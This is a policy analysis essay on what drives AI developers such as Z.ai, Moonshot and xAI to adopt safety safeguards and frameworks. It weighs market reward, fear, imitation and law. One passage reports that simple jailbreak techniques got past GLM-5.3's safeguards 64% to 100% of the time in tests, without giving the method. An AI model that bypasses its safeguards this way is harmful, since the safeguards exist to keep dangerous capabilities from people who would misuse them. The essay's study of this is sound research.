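The effect is probably weak even for hacking. A hospital doesn't become safer from hackers by buying AI from a careful developer, since hackers can use any model they like. It benefits from Moonshot's data removal whether or not it is a customer, so it has little reason to pay extra for it. Some customers would even prefer a model that is better at hacking, because their security teams use such models to test their own systems.

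Fear better explains the timing at Z.ai and Moonshot, since both added safeguards before publishing weights and aimed them at the ability that had grown. But if developers feared the worst outcomes most, they should have guarded against biological misuse first. Amodei worries more about biology than hacking because a biological attack could kill far more people and would be harder to defend against.

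Developers can only be alarmed by abilities they measure, which probably explains the difference. Hacking scores help sell a coding model, so Z.ai was already tracking them and could hardly miss the improvement. That commercial reason doesn't apply to pathogen scores, and Graylin and colleagues found that people close to China's regulators paid comparatively little attention to CBRN misuse. The market may therefore have contributed indirectly by giving developers a reason to run the tests that later worried them.

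Fear explains the strength of the safeguards much less well. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Z.ai said it had added request screening, monitoring and refusal training to GLM-5.3. A month after the weights came out, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor, and CAISI had found Z.ai's previous model fairly resistant to public jailbreaks. Regardless, Z.ai's screening and monitoring can't protect downloaded copies.

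Moonshot's data removal was sturdier, but it prevented only about a sixth of the increase in hacking ability. The two companies seem to have chosen when to act and what to target out of fear, but their wish to publish competitive open models limited how far they went.

xAI's filters against biological and chemical weapons are the hardest case for market reward, since few customers would pay for them. Fear is plausible, but a frightened developer would have added the filters before Grok 4's July launch, not in August. Imitation fits the order of events better, provided it includes copying what leaders do as well as what they write, because the leading developers had begun relying on such safeguards shortly before.

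### Why paper moved faster than protection

More than half of the risk frameworks that companies had published or announced by November 2025 dated from that year, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025*. Safeguards that withstand attack spread much more slowly. Imitation and disclosure law would both produce this pattern, because documents are easy to copy and disclosure law mostly requires documents.

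Dates and wording help distinguish the possible causes. xAI's last two revisions came just before legal deadlines and used the laws' language, so law explains them best. The Chinese industry pledge of 2024 faced no such deadline, but Singer found that some of its language was identical to that of the Seoul commitments. This looks like imitation, encouraged by a ministry's think tank.

Imitation doesn't explain which developers wrote a framework, though. Copying one takes almost no effort, yet Mistral, MiniMax and Moonshot aren't known to have published any. Moonshot changed how it trained a model without writing a policy, which is the reverse of what we'd expect from imitation.

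In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks, commitment by commitment. The table lists the material changes in xAI's three main revisions.

| xAI's revision | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| August to December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

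The December revision mostly added commitments, as one would expect from a company working through California's list of topics. In June, xAI weakened or dropped more commitments than it strengthened or added, though it covered more dangers. These counts treat all commitments equally, so xAI's firmer promise to hold back unsafe models counts no more than a minor detail. Zhu also relied on AI models for much of the coding, and no second person coded the changes independently.

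xAI published no account of what it had changed in any of these revisions, according to Zhu. California has required a published justification for material changes since January 2026, so xAI apparently didn't do all the paperwork for its June version. Law may have prompted the revision without making xAI follow every rule about it.

The pattern extends beyond xAI. Across the seven developers, 75% of material changes other than new commitments weakened, removed or relocated something. When companies explained their revisions, they did not clearly identify 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. Zhu relates this to decoupling, in which an organisation's formal rules come to differ from what it does. Companies may not intend to hide anything, since the people who write the explanations may just be proudest of the new parts. But if customers and journalists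 hear mostly about additions, a company can improve its reputation while promising less.

### How an optimist might reply

An optimist can fairly count expected laws and lawsuits as incentives. Askell and colleagues include both in their version of the argument, and xAI's revisions show that law can get a company that had done little to do more. But the theory then becomes that governments, rather than the market alone, will make safety profitable. This version gives no reason to oppose regulation and even depends on it, because companies will stop preparing for laws if they become confident that none will pass.

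The laws would also have to be strong enough to make leaving out safeguards unprofitable. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is far less than the $42 million Larkspur saves by leaving out its filter. The EU could fine Larkspur up to 3% of its revenue, or $60 million. If Larkspur cared only about money, it would buy the filter only if it thought the maximum fine was at least 70% likely, and it wouldn't think that if the regulator never fined anyone.

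Public criticism is an easier form of pressure to apply, and it probably helped produce Grok 4's model card. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's survey was already influencing discussions inside companies. Five of the nine companies took part in 2026, after little or no interest at first. But the three companies with failing grades all ignored the survey, so criticism seems to have the least influence on the companies that most need it.

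Another good reply is that the leaders' published methods make catching up cheaper. A developer that wants a bioweapon filter no longer has to invent one, but it still has to pay to run it, and the filter won't protect weights that anyone can download.

Companies also fail to copy measures that cost almost nothing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored commitments on risk governance, such as appointing a senior risk officer and involving internal auditors. A company that copied the best example of each from its competitors would have scored 75%, but the median score was 20%. No other area had a larger gap, even though other industries have used such arrangements for decades. Companies may not copy these commitments because they might let someone inside the company delay a profitable launch.

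The best defense of this optimism is that two years is a short time. Customers are still learning what to ask for, and Bengio and colleagues suggested in January 2025 that concern for reputation might strengthen incentives in the long run. The leading developers also don't seem to have abandoned their bioweapon filters to save money, as Amodei feared competitors might. That is some evidence that competition pushes developers to cut safety costs less than the simplest theory implies.

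More time would help most if AI companies could learn from small incidents, as companies in other industries often do. They already do this to some extent with hacking, because criminals and governments have used AI in real attacks. This kind of learning works badly for biological weapons, because the first clear lesson might come from an attack that kills millions of people. Waiting is also riskier with open-weight models, because a developer that recognizes the need for safeguards in 2028 can't recall a model it published in 2026.

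### How much can a few companies show?

Only about half a dozen lagging developers have a record worth studying, and most of their important steps have each happened only once. These steps also aren't independent, because AI hacking improved everywhere in 2026, and Chinese developers watched one another and faced the same government. Z.ai's delay and Moonshot's data removal might therefore have the same cause, which makes them weaker evidence than two unrelated decisions would be.

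Much of the evidence about motives also comes from the companies, which would rather cite responsibility than fear of a fine. Contracts are private, so a large customer could have demanded misuse tests without outsiders finding out. This gap in the evidence favours the optimist somewhat, because outsiders would know about a new law.

Given these limits, market reward may have played a larger part than it seems. Customers still seem unlikely to pay for strong protection against biological misuse, since under the theory they have little reason to and there is almost no sign that they have. The evidence for market reward would be much stronger if a developer with no legal duty and no alarming test result paid for a biology safeguard, let outsiders attack it, and could identify the customers who had asked for it.
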